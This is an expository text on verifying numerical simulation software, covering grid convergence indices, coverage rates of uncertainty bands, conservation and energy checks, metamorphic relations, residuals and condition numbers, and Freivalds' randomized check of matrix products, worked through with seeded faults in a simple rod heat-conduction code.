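An estimate of the error can itself be too small or too large. If both are equally likely, a band of that width around f₁ will contain the exact value only about half the time. Roache's remedy, which he proposed in *Perspective* in 1994, is to multiply the estimate by a safety factor Fs. The result is the grid convergence index, usually written as a percentage:

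GCI = Fs |(f₂ − f₁)/f₁| / (rᵖ − 1)

With only two grids, the user has to assume the value of p, and Roache recommends a safety factor of 3. With three or more grids and an observed order close to the formal one, he considers 1.25 enough. For the rod, the index is 1.25 × 0.0097 / 3, or 0.40%. The true error is 0.32%, which is inside the band.

Reporting the plain difference between the results on two grids, without dividing it by rᵖ − 1, can badly misstate the error, because a small change in the grid can make the difference small. *Comments on the Third Lisbon V&V Workshop* (Roache, 2008) gives an extreme example, in which a user runs a first-order method with 100 cells in each direction and then with 99. Here r is 100/99 and r − 1 is 1/99, so the error is 99 times the difference between the two runs.

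He also compares two more ordinary studies of the same problem. One uses a first-order method with r = 1.5 and has a difference of 3%, while the other uses a second-order method with r = 2 and has a difference of 6%. The second study has the smaller estimated error, because dividing its difference by 3 gives 2%, while dividing the first study's difference by 0.5 gives 6%. The index was originally meant for comparisons like this. Roache had asked about 200 specialists in computational fluid dynamics, the simulation of flows, and they were generally comfortable with the plain difference as a measure when a second-order method was run on a doubled grid. The divisor is then 3, so a safety factor of 3 makes the index equal to the plain difference.

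The index can also help plan the next run. Because the error shrinks like hᵖ, reducing it by a given factor requires reducing the spacing h by the p-th root of that factor. Going from 0.40% to 0.01% on the rod requires a grid about 6.4 times finer, which is 102 intervals. In three dimensions, the same refinement would multiply the number of cells by about 260, so many users of large simulations never reach the accuracy they want.

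### Clean convergence to the wrong answer

The code with the conductivity mistyped as 1.01 gives 1.04260, 1.00292 and 0.99329 on the same three grids. The observed order is 2.04 and the index is 0.40%, the same as for the correct code. But the extrapolated value is 0.9901, and the true error on the finest grid is 0.67%, well outside the 0.40% band.

The three runs could not have revealed this. Every temperature from the faulty code is the correct code's temperature divided by 1.01. The formula for p uses a ratio of differences and the index uses a difference divided by a value, so the 1.01 cancels in both. With 32 intervals, the index falls to 0.10% while the true error rises to 0.91%, because refinement brings the result closer to the exact solution for a rod with the wrong conductivity. This is why Roy insists that code verification must come first.

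The other planted mistake, reading the heat supply from the next grid point to the right, does show up in the observed order. At x = 0.75, that code gives 0.3723, 0.5815 and 0.6552, so p is 1.50. Replacing the coarsest run with the 32-interval run lowers p to 1.36. A user who knows that the method should be second order has reason to be suspicious. If that user ignores the observed order and puts p = 2 into the index with a factor of 1.25, the band extends 4.7% on each side and does not include the true value of 0.7071.

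A low observed order in a real problem is weaker evidence of a fault than a low order in a manufactured problem. A real problem may contain a sharp corner or need a finer grid than is practical, and either can lower the observed order even when the code is correct.

### When the errors do not follow the formula

All of this assumes that a single term, C·hᵖ, makes up nearly all of the error. The spacings for which this holds are called the asymptotic range. The rod problem is in this range with only four intervals, but a grid for the air flowing over a wing must at least have some points within the thin layer of slowed air at the surface before the results of refinement can be interpreted this way.

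Roy describes a check on the surface heating in a hypersonic flow over a sharp cone, which he and Frederick Blottner had computed on grids of 40 × 40, 80 × 80 and 160 × 160 cells. For a second-order method, the estimated errors on these grids should be in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1, so dividing them by those numbers should give three matching curves. The curves agreed along almost the whole cone, except where the heating rises sharply at the point the user had specified for the flow to turn turbulent. Elsewhere the error was about 0.5% on the fine grid and reached 8% on the coarse grid.

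Outside the asymptotic range, the observed order can be misleading. Suppose the exact temperature is 1 and a first-order code has an error of h − 6h². With 4, 8, 16 and 32 intervals, the code gives 0.8750, 1.0313, 1.0391 and 1.0254. The first three values seem to converge quickly. Their differences have a ratio of 20, so p comes out as 4.3 and the index as 0.05%, although the true error is 3.9%. Between the second and third grids, the change in the h² term nearly cancelled the change in the h term. Roache does not allow the formula to use an observed order above the formal one, but even with p = 1 and a safety factor of 3, the index would be only 2.3%. The fourth run reveals the problem because the temperature falls after rising twice.

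Xing and Stern (2010), in *Factors of Safety for Richardson Extrapolation*, classify such results by the ratio R = (f₂ − f₁)/(f₃ − f₂). If R is between 0 and 1, as for the rod (0.24), the changes keep the same direction and shrink, and the convergence is called monotone. If R is above 1, the changes grow. A negative R means the output changed direction, and p does not exist because the formula would need the logarithm of a negative number. In the example above, the last three grids give R = −1.75. Mixtures of first-order and second-order terms are common in flow codes, and Roache notes that Roy had shown how they can produce this behaviour.

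At a singularity, where the solution jumps or its derivatives become infinite, such as the tip of a crack, the error may still follow a power of h, but a lower one. The order drops to first at a shock, and it drops further at a jump that the flow merely carries along. For such a jump, Phillips and Roy (2014), in *Richardson Extrapolation-based Discretization Uncertainty Estimation for Computational Fluid Dynamics*, give an expected order of 2/3 for a method that is second order on smooth problems. Reducing the error tenfold then takes a grid about 32 times finer, compared with about 3 times for a smooth problem.

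A local error can reduce accuracy far away. Roache (1998) describes calculations of pollution moving through groundwater in which a single grid block represented a point source. Doubling the number of cells moved the block's centre by half a cell. Roache expected this to reduce accuracy near the source, but it also reduced the accuracy of the total discharge across distant boundaries to first order.

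Quantities from one run can also converge at different rates. In some airfoil codes, lift and drag were second-order accurate, but the twisting moment on the wing was less accurate. Each quantity the user intends to report therefore needs its own check, and it makes little sense to call a whole simulation "converged", as people commonly do.

Some simulations have no fixed answer to converge to. In large eddy simulation, the grid resolves the larger eddies in a turbulent flow, and a model accounts for those too small for the grid to resolve. If the user refines the grid towards zero spacing without changing the model, the code counts the small eddies twice, once directly and once through the model.

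### How often the band contains the true value

The safety factors came from experience and judgment, and the usual aim is for 95 out of 100 uncertainty bands to contain the exact value. Testing whether they do requires problems whose exact error is known. Eça and Hoekstra (2009), in *Evaluation of numerical error estimation based on grid refinement studies*, used manufactured solutions so that they could compare each estimate with the exact error. Others use a solution on a much finer grid in place of the exact one.

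Checking the success rate of an uncertainty formula also takes many cases. In 2008, after the third of Luís Eça and Martin Hoekstra's Lisbon workshops on the uncertainty of flow simulations, Roache complained that people were justifying new formulas with a handful of examples. If the true rate is 95%, it takes 20 cases to expect one miss, and he thought about 100 were necessary for any confidence in the figure. He would have accepted any rate from 89% to 99%.

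Xing and Stern collected 17 earlier studies of flow, heat and structures with known or very accurate solutions. These included 329 sets of three grids with monotone convergence. The index with a factor of 1.25 contained the true error in 83.9% of them. The rate was 92.6% when the observed order was within 10% of the formal order, but 45% when it was more than 10% above. As in the example with h − 6h², a high observed order p makes the divisor large and the band too narrow. At very low observed orders, all 12 bands contained the error, but they were on average about seven times as wide as needed.

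Roache's cap on p helps with this. When Xing and Stern used the formal order wherever the observed order exceeded it, the overall rate rose to 90.3%. Their own method varies the safety factor continuously with the ratio of observed to formal order. The factor is 1.6 when the two orders agree and rises steeply when the observed order is above the formal one. The resulting uncertainty estimates contained the true error in 97% of cases, but Xing and Stern had chosen the method's coefficients to exceed 95% on the same data, so the figure alone is weak evidence that the method is reliable.

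Phillips and Roy provided a better one with different data. They used three flow codes and problems with exact solutions, most of them manufactured, plus a turbulent flow over a flat plate with a benchmark from a very fine grid. They also looked at density, pressure and velocity at individual grid points, where convergence is much noisier than in totals such as drag. That made 777 combinations of grids and variables and about 1.6 million error bands. The main results were:

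| Method | Safety factor | Grids needed | Bands containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error estimate alone | 1 | 2 | 49.8% |
| Grid convergence index | 3 | 2 | 95.2% |
| Index, adjusted to the observed order | 1.25 if the order is 1.8 to 2.2, otherwise 3 | 3 | 95.8% |
| Index, with the order averaged over the grid | 1.25 | 3 | 92.6% |
| Xing and Stern | varies with the order | 3 | 97.5% |
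| Least-squares fit | mostly 1.25 or 3 | 4 or more | 97.0% |

The first row agrees with the expectation that an error estimate without a safety factor works half the time. Xing and Stern's method did as well on the new data as on their own. The 1.6 million bands are not 1.6 million independent tests, because all the points in one run share the same grid and the error at one point affects the others.

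A method can also achieve a high percentage just by using wide bands. Phillips and Roy point out that a safety factor of 1,000 might never miss but would be useless. In their comparison, the least-squares bands overestimated the error considerably more than Xing and Stern's did.

Eça and Hoekstra handle noisy convergence with a least-squares method, which fits curves to the results from more than three grids instead of drawing an exact curve through three points. *A procedure for the estimation of the numerical uncertainty of CFD calculations* (2014) fits four types of error formula and chooses between them by how closely each one fits. This is a sensible response to scatter, but Xing and Stern object that a fourth grid is often too expensive for industry.

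People disagree about what to do when results do not converge monotonically. Most studies discard these cases because Richardson's theory does not apply to them. Roache replies that the theory is needed to estimate an error but not to put a band around it, and he cites good results from flows in which up to a third of the grid points converged non-monotonically. Phillips and Roy's figures support him to some extent. They kept every point, assigning an order of 0.5 to those that oscillated, and leaving out the non-monotonic points hardly changed the percentages for most methods. For the two-grid index, leaving them out raised the rate from 95.2% to 97.0%.

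Phillips and Roy warned that the asymptotic range is relatively easy to reach for the simple flows they tested. *Assessment of Discretization Uncertainty Estimators Based on Grid Refinement Studies* (Eça, Vaz and colleagues, 2021) tested nine methods on problems closer to engineering practice. These were turbulent flows over a flat plate and an airfoil, computed with three turbulence models and several families of grids that differed in how fine they were near the surface. None of the nine methods reached 95 out of 100. Phillips and Roy also took part in this study, and their earlier tests had put several methods above that mark, so the difference probably comes more from the choice of problems than from who ran the tests. Eça and colleagues still consider the methods useful for practical simulations, but such a band is better treated as a good indication of the numerical error than as a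 guarantee with a known failure rate.

### Convergence of the solver

Programs that solve their grid equations by repeated approximation have a second kind of convergence that can be checked. Weyuker pointed out that theory often predicts how fast the approximations should approach the answer. Newton's method, for example, roughly doubles the number of correct digits at each step once it is close. A tester can therefore check the rate without knowing the answer.

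Newton's method finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly replacing a guess x with x − (x² − 2)/(2x). Starting from 1.5, the errors after one, two and three steps are about 0.0025, 0.000002 and 0.000000000002. If a programmer types 2.02 instead of 2 in the divisor, the errors become about 0.0033, 0.00004 and 0.0000004. The faulty program still converges to the square root of 2, because the correction is still zero when x² = 2. But it gains only about two correct digits per step instead of doubling the number of correct digits.

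Achi Brandt, who developed the multigrid methods that many simulation codes use to solve their grid equations, remarked that faults often show up only as slow convergence. Checking the convergence rate can therefore reveal faults in the solver that checking the final result would miss. Like the order of accuracy, the expected rate holds only under certain conditions. Even in a correct program, Newton's method may not approach a solution steadily if the first guess is poor, and it only halves the error at each step for an equation such as (x − 1)² = 0.

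A slow solver can also mislead users into stopping too early. Roy warns against judging convergence by the change from one step to the next, although many people report that change. If each step removes 1% of the error, the latest change is only 1/99 of the error that remains, so a user may see the numbers barely moving and stop. Someone comparing grids with 99 and 100 cells might make the same mistake.

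## Conservation laws, symmetries and known relations between runs

Refining a grid shows whether a program's output converges, but the output can converge to the wrong answer, as it does in the rod code with the mistyped conductivity. Theory often provides other facts that a tester can check without knowing the correct answer. For example, heat does not appear without a source, a frictionless pendulum's total energy stays constant, and heating a rod near its left end gives the mirror image of the temperatures from heating it near its right end.

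### Conservation balances

Many simulation codes divide space into cells and calculate the flow between neighbouring cells. Whatever leaves one cell must enter the next, so the internal flows cancel when the tester adds up all the cells. The change in the total stored amount must therefore equal the net flow in through the outer boundary plus what the sources supplied.

The grid equations for the rod already have this form. Let qᵢ be the heat flowing to the right between point i and point i + 1:

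qᵢ = −k (uᵢ₊₁ − uᵢ) / h

Multiplying the grid equation by h turns it into

qᵢ − qᵢ₋₁ = h fᵢ

The heat that flows out on the right, minus the heat that comes in on the left, equals the heat produced in the cell of length h around the point. With 4 intervals there are three such equations, and adding them cancels q₁ and q₂:

q₃ − q₀ = h (f₁ + f₂ + f₃)

With uniform heating of f = 8, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 24 = 6. The correct temperatures of 0.75, 1 and 0.75 give a flow of 0.75/0.25 = 3 towards each end, so the total flow is also 6. (The two half-cells at the ends of the rod produce another 2, which flows straight out.) The temperatures have settled, so the stored heat is constant. In a program that follows changing temperatures, the stored heat must change in each time step by the amount supplied minus the amount that left.

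The balance holds to within round-off on every grid, however coarse, so a tester needs only one run. A discrepancy larger than round-off means that there is a mistake or that the solver stopped too early.

The mistyped conductivity passes this check. The faulty code prints a temperature of 0.7426 next to each end and calculates the flow there as 1.01 × 0.7426/0.25 = 3.000. Any value of k would pass, because the temperatures adjust until the outflow matches the supply. The check misses the fault because it uses flows that the program calculated with the wrong conductivity. A tester who calculated them from the printed temperatures, using the correct conductivity of 1, would get a total of 5.94 instead of 6.

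The off-by-one mistake, in which the program reads the heat supply from the next grid point to the right, does upset the balance. With 4 intervals and a heat supply of π² sin πx, the computed heat leaving the three cells is 4.21, but the user supplied 5.96. Here too the tester must take the supply from the user's input, because the program's own shifted values would balance.

Balance checks are most useful for catching mistakes that give neighbouring cells different values for the flow between them. Suppose the left half of a rod has a conductivity of 1 and the right half 2, and the programmer inserts the local value into the original grid equation, using the average of 1.5 at the middle point. The equation for the middle cell then uses 1.5 for the flow to the right, while the equation for the cell receiving that flow uses 2. With 4 intervals and uniform heating of 8, the total flow towards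 the ends is 6.25, although the three cells produce only 6. The imbalance remains as the grid is refined, with the outflow tending to 8.5 and the supply to 8, and the temperatures converge to the wrong values.

### When the program enforces the property

Energy provides a similar check on moving systems. A mass on a frictionless spring obeys x″ = −ω²x, where x is its position and ω sets how fast it swings. Its energy (for a mass of 1) is E = ½v² + ½ω²x², where v is the velocity, and this should never change. The forward Euler method, the simplest way to advance the motion by a time step Δt, assumes that the velocity and acceleration stay the same throughout the step:

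xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + Δt vₙ

vₙ₊₁ = vₙ − Δt ω² xₙ

When these are substituted into the formula for the energy, the terms containing both x and v cancel, leaving

Eₙ₊₁ = (1 + ω²Δt²) Eₙ

With forward Euler and ωΔt = 0.1, the energy grows by 1% at every step. It reaches 2.70 times its starting value after 100 steps and about 21,000 times after 1,000, which is obvious in a plot. The method itself causes this growth, so the program may contain no coding mistake, but the results are useless for a long run.

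Now suppose somebody repairs the program by dividing x and v by √1.01 after each step. This restores the energy exactly, so the check always passes, but the motion is still wrong. The phase, an angle that measures how far the mass is through its swing, should advance by 0.1 radians per step. A forward Euler step advances it by arctan 0.1, or about 0.09967, and the rescaling does not change this. After 1,000 steps, about 16 full swings, the phase is 0.33 radians behind, and a mass released from x = 1 is at 0.65 when it should be at 0.86.

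Weyuker described the same problem with trigonometric functions. Checking that sin²x + cos²x = 1 tests nothing if the program calculates the cosine from the sine using that identity. If such a program gives the sine of 42° as 0.6, it will give the cosine as 0.8, and the squares will add up to 1, even though the correct values are 0.669 and 0.743.

A property that the program enforces by construction is therefore no evidence that the answer is right. Testers need to know why a program satisfies an invariant before relying on it. In the oscillator, the energy check now tests only the line that rescales the solution. Halving the time step would expose the error that the rescaling hides, because the lag over the same period falls from 0.33 to 0.083 radians. The problem is milder for the rod. Its balance holds for any conductivity because of how the grid equations are written, but a failure would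 still show that the program had set up or solved those equations incorrectly.

### Relations between runs

A balance concerns a single run, but other known facts connect several runs. If the user changes the input in a certain way, the output must change in a way that theory predicts. Software testers call such a fact a metamorphic relation. The review *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a necessary property of the intended function that involves two or more inputs and their outputs. This definition excludes the rule that a sine never exceeds 1 and the comparison of two programs on the same input, because each involves only one input.

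The tester runs the program on a source case, which can be any valid input, then transforms that input into a follow-up case and runs the program again. If the two outputs do not satisfy the expected relation, the program is faulty, though the tester may not know which output is wrong.

Several such relations hold for the rod. They appear below with three faults: the mistyped conductivity, the off-by-one mistake, and a new one, dividing by h instead of h².

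| Change to the input | Expected change in the temperatures | Conductivity 1.01 | Off-by-one | h for h² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the heat supply from left to right | Reversed | passes | fails | passes |
| Double the heat supply | Doubled | passes | passes | passes |
| Add two heat supplies together | Sum of the two separate results | passes | passes | passes |
| Raise both end temperatures by 1 | All rise by 1 | passes | passes | passes |
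| Stretch the rod and its heat supply to twice the length | Multiplied by 4 | passes | passes | fails |

The mirror test exposes the off-by-one mistake on a single grid. The supply π² sin πx is its own mirror image, so the temperatures at 0.25 and 0.75 should be equal, but with 4 intervals the faulty code prints 0.681 and 0.372. Stretching the rod exposes the missing square because the temperatures only double instead of quadrupling. The three relations in the middle detect none of these faults, but they would detect others. For example, code that added a stray constant to the heat supply would fail the doubling test.

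The 1.01 error passes every check because the faulty code correctly simulates a slightly different rod, for which all five relations also hold. Hiremath, Claus and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* that, in general, the method detects nothing if the first output is wrong and the later ones vary from it as expected.

The exact form of a fault can determine whether a relation between runs detects it. Suppose the conductivity k is an input, and compare a fault that adds 0.01 to k with one that multiplies k by 1.01. At k = 1 the two faults give identical results. Doubling k should halve the temperatures, but with the additive fault the midpoint temperature under uniform heating goes from 0.9901 to 0.4975 instead of 0.4950, so the test fails. The multiplicative fault passes because the temperatures still halve.

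### What relations have caught

Chen, Feng and Tse (2002), in *Metamorphic Testing of Programs on Partial Differential Equations*, tested a program that calculates the temperatures across a square plate with a fixed temperature along each edge. The program improves its solution in repeated sweeps and stops when the largest change at any point on the plate is small enough. They replaced one variable name in the line that computes this largest change. The altered line could reset this value to zero, making the program stop too soon.

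On the two coarsest grids, 3 × 3 and 7 × 7 points, the correct program happened to stop after the same number of sweeps as the faulty one, so the fault made no difference. The faulty program also passed the three special cases that Chen and his co-authors tried next: all four edges at the same temperature, a plate with symmetry about one axis, and a plate with symmetry about both.

Their metamorphic relation used three grids, each containing all the points of the one before. If every refinement brings the temperature at a point closer to the exact value, the value from the coarsest grid cannot lie between the values from the two finer ones, because one of the finer grids would then have moved the result away from the exact value. They compared nine points on five grids, up to 63 × 63, and the relation failed at four of the points. One was the centre, where the last three grids gave 189.93,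 189.95 and 188.66. The errors at these four points were between 0.2% and 0.7%, too small to notice on a temperature map.

However, a correct program can violate this relation. The earlier example of a correct first-order code with an error of h − 6h² violates it, because its result with 8 intervals lies between those with 16 and 32. Chen and colleagues are about right to say only that a violation gives good reason to suspect a fault.

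The plate also satisfies a stricter relation, which they did not use. Rotating the plate by a quarter turn leaves the centre where it is. Adding the results for all four orientations gives a plate with every edge at the sum of the four original edge temperatures, so the whole plate must be at that temperature. The temperature at the centre of the original plate must therefore be exactly the average of its four edge temperatures, on any of these grids. The faulty program gave 190.00 at the centre on the two coarsest grids and 188.66 on the finest, so checking this relation exposes the fault without any assumption about how errors shrink.

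An ocean-modeling example shows how much the choice of relation matters. *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application* (Hiremath, Claus and colleagues, 2020) used a small program that calculates the kinetic energy of surface currents from the height of the sea. The speed of the current is proportional to the slope of the sea surface multiplied by G/F, where G is the acceleration due to gravity and F depends on the Earth's rotation. The map's right edge joins its left edge, and its top joins its bottom. The study used two versions of the program, one of which ignored these joins.

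The equations have many symmetries that leave the energy unchanged. In the 2021 paper, Hiremath and colleagues applied several of them to the faulty version, using random sea levels on a grid of 10 × 20 points at 30 moments in time. They scaled G and F together, scaled the sea level and both coordinates together, swapped the two coordinates, and reversed each coordinate. The output agreed in all of these tests. The energy changed only when they shifted the map cyclically, so that values shifted off one edge reappeared at the other.

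This happens because the fault affects only the points along the seam where the edges join. Scaling leaves the seam where it is, and reversing or swapping coordinates maps edges onto edges, so the same pairs of neighbouring points stay separated in both runs. A cyclic shift moves the seam to a different part of the ocean, so the faulty program makes its mistake on different data. A tester who had tried a dozen scalings and reflections might reasonably have felt confident in the program despite the fault.

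Both studies began with a known fault in a small program, so they show how the method works but give little evidence of how often it succeeds. The best-controlled measurement comes from outside simulation, in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014). Computer science students received three hours of training and then had up to 90 minutes per program to write down as many relations as they could. The five Java programs did tasks such as multiplying sparse matrices (which consist mostly of zeros) and packing items into knapsacks. The students found 99 valid relations and proposed 11 invalid ones, which a trainer who knew the programs could usually spot in less than a minute.

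A tool then produced 4,733 altered versions of the programs, each with one small fault. Liu and colleagues used the unaltered program as a true oracle and ran about 1,000 tests per program with each method. They scored a relation at 0 if it caught no more faults than waiting for the program to crash, and at 1 if it caught as many as the oracle. Of the 99 relations, 55 scored at least 0.5 and 19 scored at least 0.9. When all the relations for a program were used together, the combined score was at least 0.95 for every program. It was above 1 for three programs because the transformed inputs sometimes triggered faults that the oracle's random inputs did not.

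The students' relations also revealed three real faults in the published programs before the experiment itself began. One was an array entry numbered 0 instead of 1 in the matrix program, and 17 of the 22 relations for that program detected it.

These results are impressive, but they don't justify expecting similar scores from a climate model. The programs had between 153 and 929 lines and a correct output that the oracle could match exactly. The seeded faults were changes such as replacing one arithmetic or comparison operator with another. Many of these alter the output drastically, whereas a physical constant that is wrong by 1% may not. Tsong Yueh Chen, who introduced metamorphic testing with colleagues in 1998, co-wrote both this study and the 2018 review, so more measurements from people with no stake in the method would be useful.

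Real faults found in widely used software provide independent support for testing with metamorphic relations. The review by Chen and colleagues describes work by Le and colleagues on C compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. Le and colleagues deleted the statements that a program did not execute on a given input, compiled the shortened program, and checked that it still behaved the same on that input. This found more than 100 faults in two popular compilers. Earlier researchers who used metamorphic relations on compilers had found only two faults, one in each compiler they tested. In a scientific example from the same review, testers added a connection of zero strength to a gene network, which should have changed nothing, and exposed a fault in the program that analysed such networks.

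### Finding relations

Most relations come from somebody who understands the problem and thinks about what should not matter, such as the direction in which the rod is numbered or where the map is cut. Kanewala and Bieman point out that a manual search like this can miss important relations. What people find also depends on how they describe the problem. Chen and colleagues give the example of the sine, which has the series

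sin x = x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − …

The power series for sin x has only odd powers, which makes sin(−x) = −sin x easy to see. The relation sin(π − x) = sin x is hard to see from the series but follows readily from the geometric definition. For a simulation, it may therefore help to look for relations in the differential equation, the grid equations and the physical system separately.

Liu and colleagues summarise earlier work by Chen and others, which suggests as a rule of thumb that the two runs should make the program behave as differently as possible. Doubling the rod's heat supply makes the code do the same operations on doubled numbers, so most mistakes double too. The cyclic shift in the ocean program worked because it sent different data through the faulty part.

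The Kiel group wants to automate the search. They look for a transformation g of the input X that leaves the output f(X) unchanged. Doing nothing to the input always works, so their method has to reward transformations that differ from those it already has. It looks for the g that minimises

|f(g(X)) − f(X)| / (ε + D)

averaged over inputs, where D is the product of the squared distances between g(X) and the results of all the transformations found so far, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The top of the fraction is small when the output barely changes. The bottom is small, and the cost therefore large, when g is nearly a repeat. The search starts from random transformations, makes random changes and mostly keeps those that reduce the cost. To keep the search manageable, it considers only transformations that multiply the input by a matrix and add an offset.

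Hiremath and colleagues describe this as work in progress. They suspect that the relations it finds are chains of several simpler ones, which makes them hard to explain in terms of a real ocean. Chen and colleagues raise a more basic problem with any method that infers relations by running the program. If the program is faulty, the relations may be too. In the ocean example, a search on the faulty version would discard cyclic shifts because they change its output, but these are the only relations that reveal the fault. Relations found this way need a theoretical justification before a tester can use them to judge correctness. Without one, they are still useful for checking that a later version of the program behaves like an earlier one.

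### How many are enough

According to the review by Chen and colleagues, three to six diverse relations were enough on average to reveal at least 90% of the faults that an oracle could detect in the student experiment. The diversity of the relations is important but hard to measure. Testers usually seed faults and count how many the relations reveal, but the result depends on how well the faults are chosen.

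Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing*, propose a measure of test adequacy that needs no seeded faults. The tester chooses an ordinary goal for the test inputs, such as executing every statement in the program. For that goal, a statement counts as fully tested only if some input that reaches it is used with at least k different relations. If k is 3 and the best such input is used with only one relation, the statement scores a third. The test's adequacy is the average score over all statements.

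They tried this on seven programs, including a phone-bill calculator, an airline baggage-fee calculator and the text-search tool grep. Higher scores were associated with more detected faults. The benefit of adding relations levelled off at two or three per input, depending on how thoroughly the inputs covered the program. They also found a real fault in a small text-processing program that researchers had used in testing studies for more than a decade.

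None of the seven was a numerical simulation, and the rod example shows how the measure could mislead for simulations. The rod code has no branches, so any input executes every statement. Testing a single input with the doubling, adding and end-temperature relations therefore earns the full score for k = 3, but it detects none of the three faults in the table. A tester who counts relations still has to work out which faults each one can detect.

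*A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) also argues that testers lacked an equivalent of the traditional count of seeded faults caught, one that would measure how well a set of relations detects the kinds of fault that matter in scientific code. These include violations of conservation laws and wrong orders of convergence. A simulation developer would learn more from seeding a wrong constant, a shifted index and a broken boundary condition than from swapping plus signs for minus signs.

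Relations become much stronger when the tester also knows a few correct answers. The 2018 review describes semi-proving, which analyses a program symbolically to prove that a relation holds for every input, instead of testing it on a few. Suppose a tester had used it to prove that the rod code satisfies the doubling and adding relations, and the general scaling that goes with them. With 4 intervals, any heat supply is a combination of three supplies, each with heat at a single grid point. If the code is correct for those three, it must be correct for every heat supply on that grid. All three are easy to solve by hand. A supply of 1 at the middle point alone should give a temperature of 0.0625 there, but the code with the mistyped conductivity gives 0.0619.

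## Checking a single answer by substituting it back

Refinement and metamorphic relations both need several runs of a program. For some problems, a tester can check the answer from a single run, because checking it takes much less work than finding it. Splitting 8,051 into two factors by hand takes a while, but multiplying 83 by 97 to confirm the answer takes seconds. Similarly, substituting a proposed solution into an equation often takes only simple arithmetic, even though solving the equation may be hard. The residual is the difference between the two sides after the substitution.

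For the rod with 4 intervals and uniform heating of 8, the correct temperatures of 0.75, 1 and 0.75 satisfy all three grid equations, so the residual is zero. The code with the mistyped conductivity prints 0.7426, 0.9901 and 0.7426. These values make the left side of the first equation 16(2 × 0.7426 − 0.9901), or 7.92 instead of 8, and the other two equations give the same result. The residual of 0.08 exposes the fault on the user's own problem without the tester needing to know any correct temperature.

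As with the heat balance, the tester has to use the correct conductivity. Many solvers report their own residual, but here it would be zero, which shows only that the solver solved the equations it was using. Even a zero residual in the correct grid equations does not rule out discretisation error, which made the midpoint 5% too hot in the sine problem on the same grid.

### Which problem has this answer?

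Whether a residual of 0.08 matters depends on how precisely the user knows the problem. The backward error is the smallest change to the problem that would make the program's answer exact. If a program gives 1.414 as the square root of 2, that answer is the exact square root of 1.999396, so the backward error is 0.03%. Weyuker took an example of this kind of reasoning from the numerical analyst John Rice.

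The faulty rod temperatures are exactly right for a heat supply of 7.92 instead of 8, a change of 1%. If the user measured the heat supply with a meter that is accurate to 2%, the true supply could well be 7.92, and the answer is as good as the data allow. For a user who knows the supply to 0.1%, it is not good enough. (The fault is still worth fixing in both cases, since the next user may have a better meter.)

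### A small residual with a large error

A small backward error does not guarantee an accurate answer. Consider the equations

x + y = 2

x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

The solution is x = 1 and y = 1. If a program prints (2, 0), it satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by only 0.0001, yet both numbers are wrong by 1. If another program prints (1.01, 1.01), it misses both equations by about 0.02, 200 times as much, but its numbers are wrong by only 0.01, so a tester who compared the programs by their residuals would choose the less accurate program.

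On a graph, the two equations are almost parallel lines, so a point can be very close to both and still be far from where they cross.

The condition number measures how badly this can go. Write the equations as Ax = b, where A is the matrix of coefficients and b holds the right-hand sides. Let x̂ be the computed answer and r = b − Ax̂ its residual. Since b = Ax, the residual is also A(x − x̂), and the error is therefore

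x − x̂ = A⁻¹r

Let ‖v‖ be the largest entry of a vector v, ignoring signs, and ‖A‖ the largest factor by which multiplying by A can increase that size. The error is then at most ‖A⁻¹‖ ‖r‖, while ‖b‖ is at most ‖A‖ ‖x‖. Together these give

‖x − x̂‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ κ ‖r‖ / ‖b‖, where κ = ‖A‖ ‖A⁻¹‖

The factor κ is the condition number. Here ‖A‖ is 2.0001 and ‖A⁻¹‖ is 20,001, so κ is about 40,000. The residual of (2, 0) is 0.005% of b, so the error could be as large as κ times that, or 200%. The actual error is 100%. The residual would have to be less than 0.000025% of b to guarantee an error below 1%.

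Improving the program cannot remove this sensitivity. The exact solution becomes (2, 0) if the second right-hand side is 2 instead of 2.0001. If the right-hand sides came from measurements with three reliable digits, both (1, 1) and (2, 0) would be consistent with the data.

For the rod, κ grows as the grid gets finer, from 8 with 4 intervals to 512 with 32. The inequality then greatly overestimates the error, and the simpler bound ‖A⁻¹‖ ‖r‖ is more useful. On all the grids used here ‖A⁻¹‖ is 1/8, so no temperature can differ from the exact solution of the grid equations by more than an eighth of the largest residual. With the mistyped conductivity, the largest residual is 0.0792, and an eighth of that is 0.0099, which is exactly the error at the midpoint. In larger problems, computing A⁻¹ would take more work than solving the equations, so numerical libraries usually estimate ‖A⁻¹‖ instead.

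### Checking at random

Some results can be cheap to check even though they do not solve an equation in the usual sense. Suppose a program claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, and so does repeating it. Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a much cheaper test:

1. Draw a vector r of 1,000 random zeros and ones.
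2. Calculate Br, then multiply the result by A.
3. Calculate Cr and compare it with A(Br).

This takes three million multiplications. A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes with probability at most 1/2. To see why, suppose C is wrong. Then D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. Row i of Dr is this entry times rⱼ, plus terms that depend on the other random digits. Whatever those digits are, the total is zero for at most one of the two equally likely values of rⱼ.

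In a small example, the chance of missing a mistake reaches the limit of 1/2. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program prints a matrix C with 51 as the last entry. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the check misses the mistake. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the check catches it. Of the four possible vectors, only the two with a 1 in second place catch the mistake.

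With 20 independent random vectors, a wrong product has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing. For the large matrices, the 20 checks take 60 million multiplications, or 6% of the original work. The guarantee holds for any mistake in the product, because the only randomness is in the tester's choice of vectors. The vectors must stay secret until the program has printed its answer, since somebody who knew them could construct a wrong product that passes. The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic. If the computer rounds, the tester has to allow a small difference, and an error below that allowance can pass every time.

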